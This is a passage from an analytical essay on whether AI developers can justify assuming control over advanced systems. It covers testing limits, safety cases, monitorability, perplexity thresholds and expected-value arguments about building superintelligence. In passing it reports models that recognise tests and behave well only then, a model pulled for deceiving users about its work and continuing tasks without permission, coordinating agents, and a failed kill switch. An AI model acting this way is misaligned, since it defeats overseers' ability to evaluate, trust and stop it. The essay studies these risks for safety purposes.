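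Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers took over the flight controls. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. To show this by the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they would need 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish reliability this high.

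They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The shortcut relies on the versions failing independently. If they do, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases. A developer who uses one AI model to watch another faces the same problem.

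Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), examined how well a program's record of running without failure predicts its future reliability. Someone who initially knows almost nothing about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of lasting another t hours. More generally, the chance that it lasts s more hours is t/(t + s). The same formula works for tests, so after 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance of passing a further million is about one in 1,000. To be 99% sure that the program will pass the next 1,000 tests, testers must first see it pass 99,000 without a failure.

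Littlewood and Strigini claimed that nobody could know beforehand that aircraft software was as safe as the regulators required, though they did not claim it was unsafe. Other evidence, such as a careful design process or success with earlier products, adds some confidence, but they thought it was far too weak to show that the chance of failure was as low as one in a billion.

### Why tests of AI count for less

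All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, its good behaviour in the tests it recognises may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. If only 50 of the 1,000 clean tests were realistic enough to pass for real use, only those 50 count, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 6%. Testers will seldom know which 50 they were. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) that models will become still better at detecting tests, and that today's main methods of auditing alignment will become less reliable.

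Tests can miss failures even when the model isn't hiding anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for a long time. Once staff began to use it, it failed in new ways that none of the company's existing evaluations had captured. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new evaluations from those failures, and later restored limited access.

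Users' requests aren't a random sample either, because some users search for the one request in a million that gets past the safeguards, and tell others when they find it. Copies of a model can also fail together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did once they could exchange messages. A thousand runs may therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

A clean record also belongs to the model that earned it. When a developer trains a more capable successor, the count goes back to zero unless there is some reason to think that the two models fail alike. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the underlying worry as a gap between what AI can do and what people can prevent:

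G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Sienicki and Sienicki admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can compute the gap, and that a growing gap wouldn't by itself prove that the safeguards had become inadequate. The formula is still a useful reminder that a successful test reflects the gap only at the time of the test. They add that research on a particular failure can establish that it happens, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

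### When the argument itself is wrong

Since tests cannot establish very low risks, anyone who claims such a risk has to rely on theory or calculation, and these may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), show how to allow for this. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

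An expert who calculates a risk of one in a million has calculated only P(X | A). Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the expert is mistaken, so refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would barely reduce the risk.

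A second argument for the same conclusion helps much more, provided its flaws are independent of the first argument's. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about one in 90,000. Two arguments that share an assumption don't reduce the risk this much.

The result also depends heavily on the 10%. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) is roughly the risk one would have assumed without the argument. For a new phone app, the risk of a global catastrophe is almost zero, so an error in the proof of its safety makes little difference. For a machine more capable than its makers, informed people's estimates vary widely, but many are far above one in a million.

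The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 exceeded its predicted yield because the designers had left out a reaction, not because they had made an arithmetical error. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses readily, but they treated lithium-7, the larger part, as nearly inert. Very fast neutrons split lithium-7 as well, releasing tritium and another neutron. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September. No margin of error calculated from the reactions the designers had included would have warned them.

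### Safety cases

In nuclear power and other dangerous industries, operators have to write down their whole argument for safety so that others can check it for omissions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The burden of proof is on the operator, so a regulator does not have to show that the plant is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI, and to training as well as release. Developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop at all, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

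Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

| Argument | What the developer has to show | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Testers did not bring out everything it can do |
| Control | Measures around the system would stop it | The system finds a gap in the measures |
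| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but would not | It behaves well only when it expects a test |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | The advisers are wrong or untrustworthy |

"Control" here covers only constraints and oversight, which is narrower than Chin and colleagues' definition. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the list as their systems get stronger. Inability is the simplest to test, but at some point it stops being true. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence by August that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. The company could therefore no longer count on inability for hacking. Deference is circular in the same way as Good's proviso that the machine should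 tell people how to control it.

A written argument can also be worthless. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which is the same reason Clifford's shipowner trusted his ship.

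The people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had treated it as paperwork to support a conclusion they already held. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename such documents "risk cases" so that people would write them to find dangers. The new name might help a little, but it matters more that the writers are free and willing to report that the aircraft is unsafe. If an AI company announces a release date before anyone writes the safety case, the writers will find it difficult to report that the system is unsafe.

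### What proof can add

Formal verification avoids the limits of sampling, since it proves that a program meets a specification on every possible input. Its best-known success is seL4, the small central part of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. A team in Australia finished proving it correct in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) applied formal verification to neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that a network recommends a sharp right turn when another aircraft comes close from the left. Each of those networks had 300 nodes. A leading language model has billions of weights, and nobody knows how to state "does not harm people" as precisely as a rule about turning right.

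An argument that relies on a proof can also be flawed. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified systems and found 16 bugs. The mistakes were in the specifications, the verification tools, or the assumptions about the rest of the computer, and none were in the part that the proofs covered.

The undecidability results still allow proofs about particular programs, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that any practical way around these results makes the system less general, the checking slower or the guarantee less exact. A developer who freezes a model after testing it gives up generality, which is often a reasonable tradeoff for a commercial product.

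At present, proof is probably most useful for the software around a model. A sandbox, a permission system and an off switch can be small programs with requirements that engineers can write down. Proving them correct would strengthen the case for control without requiring anyone to understand the model. It would not protect against an agent that persuades a person to open the sandbox.

### The standards on offer

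In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, among others. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This would take the decision away from the companies that stand to profit. But agreement among scientists is only a sign that good evidence exists, and the signatories do not specify what that evidence would be or how large a majority makes a consensus.

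Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that to train AI, a developer must have an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced that outside researchers would help look for weaknesses in its defences. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not say whether this work would assess if a model could remain under human control. Finding holes in a sandbox is useful, but it addresses a narrower question than whether humans can keep control of a model. At the same Security Council session, Amodei asked for common global standards for testing whether people could lose control of a model, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

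Six days after Altman's speech, OpenAI published guidelines titled "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress if the rate exceeds a set threshold. They should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and keep the programs that grade a model from seeing its chain of thought. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

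In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines give the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist a say in approvals, and he would add the board and ordinary technical staff. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would improve the evidence considerably, because blocked attempts are far more common than disasters and show much sooner whether a model's aims are getting worse.

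By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The post also concedes that OpenAI "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During training it therefore depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, which Clymer and colleagues would call a control argument. OpenAI expects to depend more on alignment as a model gains wider access. Evidence that a model is trustworthy therefore matters most at release, but a model's ability to recognise tests undermines this kind of evidence the most.

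In September, OpenAI decided not to release its candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra because of such evidence. The candidate deceived users about what it had done more often than its predecessor, and continued tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. It is better evidence of restraint than any guideline, though it would be stronger if a published threshold had bound the company.

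### Limits measured in perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They accept Aguirre's point that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

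They want to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. A language model gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next in a text. To calculate log-perplexity, testers take a text the model has not seen, note the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms. A lower score means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct piece rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

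Perplexity is the closest equivalent yet proposed to Fermi's multiplication factor, a single number that developers can track as they approach a limit. But Fermi knew which value was critical and why. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 and writes that he does not know what they will be. Perplexity may therefore be a good signal of when to pause and examine a model, but it gives developers little idea of what to look for.

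Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability. The score also doesn't improve when a model reasons step by step, although such reasoning makes the model far more capable.

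That last weakness is serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. Under a limit set in perplexity alone, that progress would hardly have counted. The problem of comparing laboratories looks easier to solve, since Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, measured one of its own models on OpenAI's test data and got 0.819.

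OpenAI's first principle also concerns intelligence *relative to people*, which perplexity can't measure. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next piece of a text than even quite small language models of the time. By that measure, machines had passed people before ChatGPT was released. Comparing AI with people would therefore depend on the other tests, which OpenAI has not specified.

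Critics have focused on what the proposal leaves unspecified. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the safety milestone for passing a limit, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Downes (2026), in a comment also called *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the text a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little unfair to the second principle, which would bind a developer once someone set the thresholds, but until then no company can break it. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Amodei called the same day for laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing.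 Such laws could provide the missing verifier.

The most useful part of the proposal is its use of monitorability as the criterion for passing the first threshold. OpenAI defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Unlike safety, monitorability is a property testers can measure, by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors catch. By the rule of three, though, a monitor that catches all of 300 planted cases may still miss 1% of such cases in future, and it may miss more of any kind that nobody thought to plant.

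### Seven conditions

None of these standards is complete, but together with the limits of testing they suggest what a developer would need before reasonably assuming that people will control a system.

1. The claim is specific. It names the system, the setting, the period and the failures it excludes, so that events could show it to be false.
2. The system has passed tests that it could have failed. There are enough of them for the failure rate in the claim, and they were realistic enough that the system did not recognise them.
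3. There is a reason why the results extend from the tests to real use, and from this system to the next. Fermi had a theory of how neutrons multiply. A developer needs at least a trend that has correctly predicted the behaviour of several earlier models.
4. People who do not depend on the developer have reviewed the argument. They chose what to examine and could publish what they found.
5. The stated risk includes the chance that the argument is wrong.
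6. The developer has tested its means of stopping the system under realistic conditions. According to TechSpot, a kill switch failed during OpenAI's September escape.
7. The developer decided beforehand which results would make it stop.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing serious alerts meets the last condition, because everyone knows in advance what will trigger a pause. Help Net Security reports that the limit covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" and did not say how much would be enough. Without a stated threshold, a company under commercial pressure can decide at any time that it has enough evidence.

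A developer that meets all seven conditions may still turn out to be wrong, but it would then have been unlucky rather than negligent.

### An imagined release

Suppose a company wants to release Heron, an AI agent that maintains software for other businesses. The company claims that over the next 12 months Heron will damage outsiders' systems in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, and that staff will be able to stop every copy within ten minutes.

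| Condition | What the company has | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | A failure rate, a period and a time limit for stopping | Yes |
| Tests it could have failed | 60,000 clean tests, but Heron's reasoning mentions a possible test in 42,000 of them | No |
| Reason why results extend | Test tasks drawn at random from customers' real jobs; no trend from earlier models | For this version only |
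| Independent review | Outside reviewers picked their own transcripts and published without the company's approval | Yes |
| Allowance for argument failure | A published risk that includes the reviewers' doubts | Yes |
| Tested way to stop | A drill stopped every copy on the company's servers in six minutes; some customers will run Heron on their own machines | In part |
| Stopping rules | A signed list of results that end the release, with a named person on duty | Yes |

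By the rule of three, 60,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of one failure in 20,000 tasks, half the rate the claim allows. But Heron seems to have recognised 42,000 of these as tests, and may have behaved well in them for that reason. The remaining 18,000 support a limit of only one in 6,000. To support its claim, the company needs another 12,000 failure-free tests that Heron mistakes for real work. Even these might not be enough, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

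The company first calculated a one-in-a-million risk of irreversible harm for the year. The reviewers estimated a 2% chance that the company's argument was mistaken, in which case they put the risk at 0.5%. That raised the total to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the first figure, and the company published the larger number. Publishing it doesn't make the risk acceptable, but customers and regulators can now judge it.

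So it isn't yet reasonable for the company to assume that it can control Heron. The assumption could become reasonable within a few months if the company ran more realistic tests and kept every copy of Heron on its own servers. It would then apply only to this version, and the successor planned for the spring would need its own tests.

If Heron were a superintelligence, more time and care would not be enough to close the gaps. Nobody knows how to build a test that such a system could not recognise. No trend from weaker models has been shown to hold for one that could defeat its overseers. A drill in which the system lets people stop it is poor evidence if the system might resist at other times. The company could still write a specific claim, invite reviewers and sign its stopping rules, but it would have no good reason to believe the claim.

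## Whether going ahead is justified when control is uncertain

A company with no good reason to believe it can control a system may still think building it is a gamble worth taking. Whether the company is right depends on how bad a loss of control would be, what people would give up by waiting, and what they could learn in the meantime.

### A choice with numbers

Suppose a superintelligence that people control would have a value of 100, losing control of it would have a value of −1,000, and the chance of control is 90%. Building it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is worse than the value of 0 from never building it.

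Suppose that a test in five years will settle whether people can control the system, and that each year of delay reduces the value of success by 2%. After five years, success is worth 100 × 0.98⁵, or about 90. The test has a 90% chance of showing that people can control the system, in which case they build it. Otherwise, they leave it unbuilt and lose nothing. Waiting is worth about 0.9 × 90 = 81.

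If a loss of control would cost only 100, building now is worth 80, and waiting is still worth 81.

| Choice | Value if loss costs 1,000 | Value if loss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −10 | 80 |
| Wait five years for a decisive test | 81 | 81 |
| Wait five years, learn nothing, then build | −19 | 71 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

Option value, in economics, is what people gain by delaying an irreversible choice until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in a 1974 article about whether to develop wild land, and the French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. A planner who leaves a valley wild can still flood it later, but can't undo the flooding. If he uses only today's average forecast and ignores what he will learn later, he will therefore choose the irreversible option too often. In the first column, the best choice without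 waiting is never to build, so the option to wait is worth 81. In the second column, it is worth about 1.

If we learn nothing by waiting, waiting has no option value. It is then worse than building now if the gamble is worth taking, and worse than never building if it isn't. Waiting can also help if research makes the system safer in the meantime. If five years of research raised the chance of control from 90% to 95%, building then would be worth about 36 in the first column, even without a test.

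No real test of a superintelligence would be decisive. Suppose the test always passes a controllable system but also passes an uncontrollable one with probability q. In the first column, where the stakes are high, waiting is worth 81 − 100q. Even if the test misses half of the uncontrollable systems, waiting is worth 31, which is enough to justify the delay. In the second column, where building now is already a good gamble, waiting is worth 81.4 − 10q and beats building now only if the test misses fewer than about one in seven.

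### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to publicize the danger of superintelligence, has since made a careful case for accepting a large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it he will die anyway, and if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them.

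His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy provided that

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each future year of life 3% less than the year before it, the limit under Bostrom's original assumptions would be about 44%.

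The choice between now and never leaves out waiting, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives existing people the most years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

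| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The first row shows the case where waiting achieves nothing. In Bostrom's model, launching immediately is then the best choice even at a 95% risk of killing everyone, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years, which is more than 40.

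The short delays in the other rows result largely from a simplification. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. But his formula uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. That rate is more than three times too high for the next few years, the period a short delay would cover. With 0.76% in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. This overcorrects somewhat, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, the case for launching within months is weaker than it appears from the table.

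Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In these models, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. The best plan then has no fixed launch date, and people launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. Bostrom adds that this helps only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

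Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, partly because a pause could go wrong in practice. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. It might drive the work into secret or military projects. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a dangerous jump in progress when it ended. A short pause might also become a permanent ban, which would remove the option of going ahead later that the pause was meant to preserve.

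### What growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how great a risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. People should use it as long as another year's growth is worth more to them than the lives they put at risk. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their average yearly consumption. This multiple rises as they get richer, because extra money adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop using AI when the multiple reaches ten, the ratio of 10% growth to 1% risk.

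How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (economists call this log utility), people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is 2%. If the AI carries a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, they should not use it at all in any of these cases.

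Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up". His second model avoids them by asking what one-off risk of extinction would be just worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The figures in the last column are surprisingly low because well-being has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. With risk aversion of 2, an average American today is at 6 on a scale that ends at 7, so infinite wealth would raise their well-being by only a sixth. Longer life has no such ceiling, so the figures in the middle column are much higher. Jones's results therefore support Bostrom's argument only if AI greatly reduces deaths. Someone who expects AI only to make people rich should accept a risk of a few per cent at most, unless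 their utility is close to logarithmic.

Like Bostrom's simplest model, this one compares going ahead with AI now to never going ahead. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI for as long as people can still lower the risk. Houlden's extension of the model (2024) allows for pauses, and since its code was corrected in August 2025, its results have included cases where pausing is best.

### The freedom to innovate

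Others defend going ahead on principle. The precautionary principle permits people to restrict an activity before science has proved it harmful. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a rival, the proactionary principle, to protect the freedom to innovate and place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. He argued that people should count the losses from a restriction, including benefits they would never see. This is a sound rule for most inventions, because people can correct their mistakes with them. But More also gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, so even his principle may support restrictions on a machine that nobody could stop.

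The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowdown of AI will cause deaths and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". An article in *Persuasion*, replying to a call for a ban on superintelligence, makes the same point more moderately. Its author thinks talk of machines wiping out humanity misrepresents the technology, and that hampering AI might deprive people of tools they need against pandemics or an asteroid.

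Andreessen counts the deaths that delay would cause but not those it might prevent. A 1% risk of killing everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths, compared with the 62 million people who die in a year. A one-year delay that cut the risk by one percentage point would therefore save lives on balance, even if superintelligence ended all death the day it arrived.

### Russian roulette

Bostrom offers the surgery comparison as a correction to *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023). Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy think that people cannot control an AI that improves itself, because people could not explain or predict its decisions, or check any such explanations and predictions. They compare building one to playing Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber". They want companies to prove their products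 safe before release, and they call for a pause, since "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence."

Hunt and Yampolskiy disagree with Bostrom mainly about whose interests count, rather than about the size of the risk. Under Bostrom's simplest model, going ahead is still justified when the risk is 83%, the equivalent of live rounds in five chambers out of six. Hunt and Yampolskiy would have to put the risk above 97% to change that result. They reject his premise that only the interests of people now alive count, and follow the philosopher Toby Ord in counting everyone who might live over the next billions of years. Bostrom leaves those people out deliberately and says that he is examining only one part of the question. In earlier work that counted them, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

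The same facts can support opposite choices, depending on whose interests count. If the risk from superintelligence is 10% today and research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point. By Bostrom's formula, launching at once is then best for people alive today, because even at the lower death rate of 0.76%, they are more likely to die during that year than to benefit from the added safety.

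Ordinary deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, because new people are born. Waiting to deploy powerful AI therefore endangers humanity only if something else may destroy it first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concludes that people should wait until another year of safety work would add less to humanity's chance of survival than that year's other dangers would take away. If those dangers come to 0.1% a year, and a successful superintelligence would end them, people should wait under this model until the risk from AI has fallen to about 2%, which takes more than 30 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes more generally that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and to raise it if not.

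Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. In one of Jones's examples, AI doubles the lifespan of every future generation, and a planner who gives all generations equal weight should accept a risk of up to 50%. But this example, too, compares building AI now with never building it. A 30-year delay would be a very small loss relative to an enormous future, so someone who counts future people has a strong reason to wait if waiting lowers the risk. If Hunt and Yampolskiy are right that control is impossible, research will never lower the risk, and their argument is a reason never to build superintelligence rather than a reason to pause.

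The surgery comparison is therefore fair to each person alive but misleading about humanity. Every person will eventually die, but humanity as a whole has no fatal condition. A failed operation also kills only one patient, while losing control of powerful AI could kill everyone.

### Choosing by the worst case

The German philosopher Hans Jonas also thought that what matters is humanity as a whole. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that when technology could destroy human life on earth, people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. He held that a person may gamble with what belongs to him but not with the existence of humanity. Jonas allowed one kind of exception, for a statesman who risks everything to save his nation from destruction, but not for one who does so to make a tolerable life better.

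Bostrom in effect appeals to that exception in his comparison, which presents superintelligence as a rescue from death. But ordinary death is not the kind of destruction Jonas meant, because humanity has always survived it. If some other danger were about to end humanity and only a superintelligence could prevent it, Jonas's rule would be much less of an obstacle.

Jonas doesn't specify how likely the bad forecast has to be. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), sets out when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. He takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and the other options have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the feared outcomes are realistic,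 so that people don't have to guard against every harm they can imagine.

The first condition holds fairly well for superintelligence, given how much informed estimates differ. The fourth has been harder to deny since the incidents of 2026, though they were far from a takeover. People disagree mainly about the second. Someone young and comfortable may be content with life as it is, but a guarantee that things will stay the same offers very little to someone with a fatal illness. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch. Whether the third condition holds depends on how bad the worst outcome of waiting could be. If delay could also end in catastrophe, choosing by the worst case gives no clear answer.

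Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, turns this last problem into a general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die while they wait. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. He thinks people who find guidance in the principle are looking at only some of the risks. He still defends a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

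The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the objection fails if people apply the principle consistently. They must first say how serious a harm has to be, and how good the evidence for it, to call for a precaution. They may then take a precaution only if the same standard doesn't forbid it. Among the precautions that pass, they should prefer the one with the fewest side effects.

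Suppose the standard is a plausible mechanism for irreversible harm to all of humanity. Building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control meets that standard. A two-year halt to the largest training runs does not, because humanity could continue after losing two years of medical progress, even though the loss would be very bad. A permanent worldwide ban that governments enforced by threatening nuclear war might meet it, in which case the ban would fail Steel's test. The principle therefore doesn't forbid everything, but it supports a moderate pause more easily than an unlimited one. This conclusion depends heavily on who sets the standard, and Andreessen would certainly set a different one.

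### People who never agreed

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these calculations leave out a step. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives as a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse, and few people think the driver has the right to jump without asking.

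In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also thinks most people would reject Bostrom's trade. They would not accept a 95% risk of dying in 2030, or even a 1% risk, for a chance of living to 1,000. Häggström asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's people, not everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

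People impose risks on each other without asking. Drivers slightly endanger the pedestrians they pass, and airlines slightly endanger the people under their flight paths. These practices are acceptable because the risk to each person is very small, nearly everyone shares the benefits, and the people at risk can change the rules through their governments or win compensation if they are hurt. Developers of superintelligence could plausibly promise shared benefits, but they can't promise that the risk will be small, and an irreversible loss of control would leave nobody to change the rules or pay compensation.

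A better objection to Häggström is that waiting also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a cancer patient who has no vote on a pause that delays her cure. This harm is serious, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for everyone else, just as one patient's willingness to take a risk doesn't entitle a surgeon to operate on the whole ward. Because waiting does harm, those who call for a pause need public consent too, and a healthy majority shouldn't simply outvote the sick. Future people can't vote at all, so even a worldwide majority in favour would settle only part of the question.

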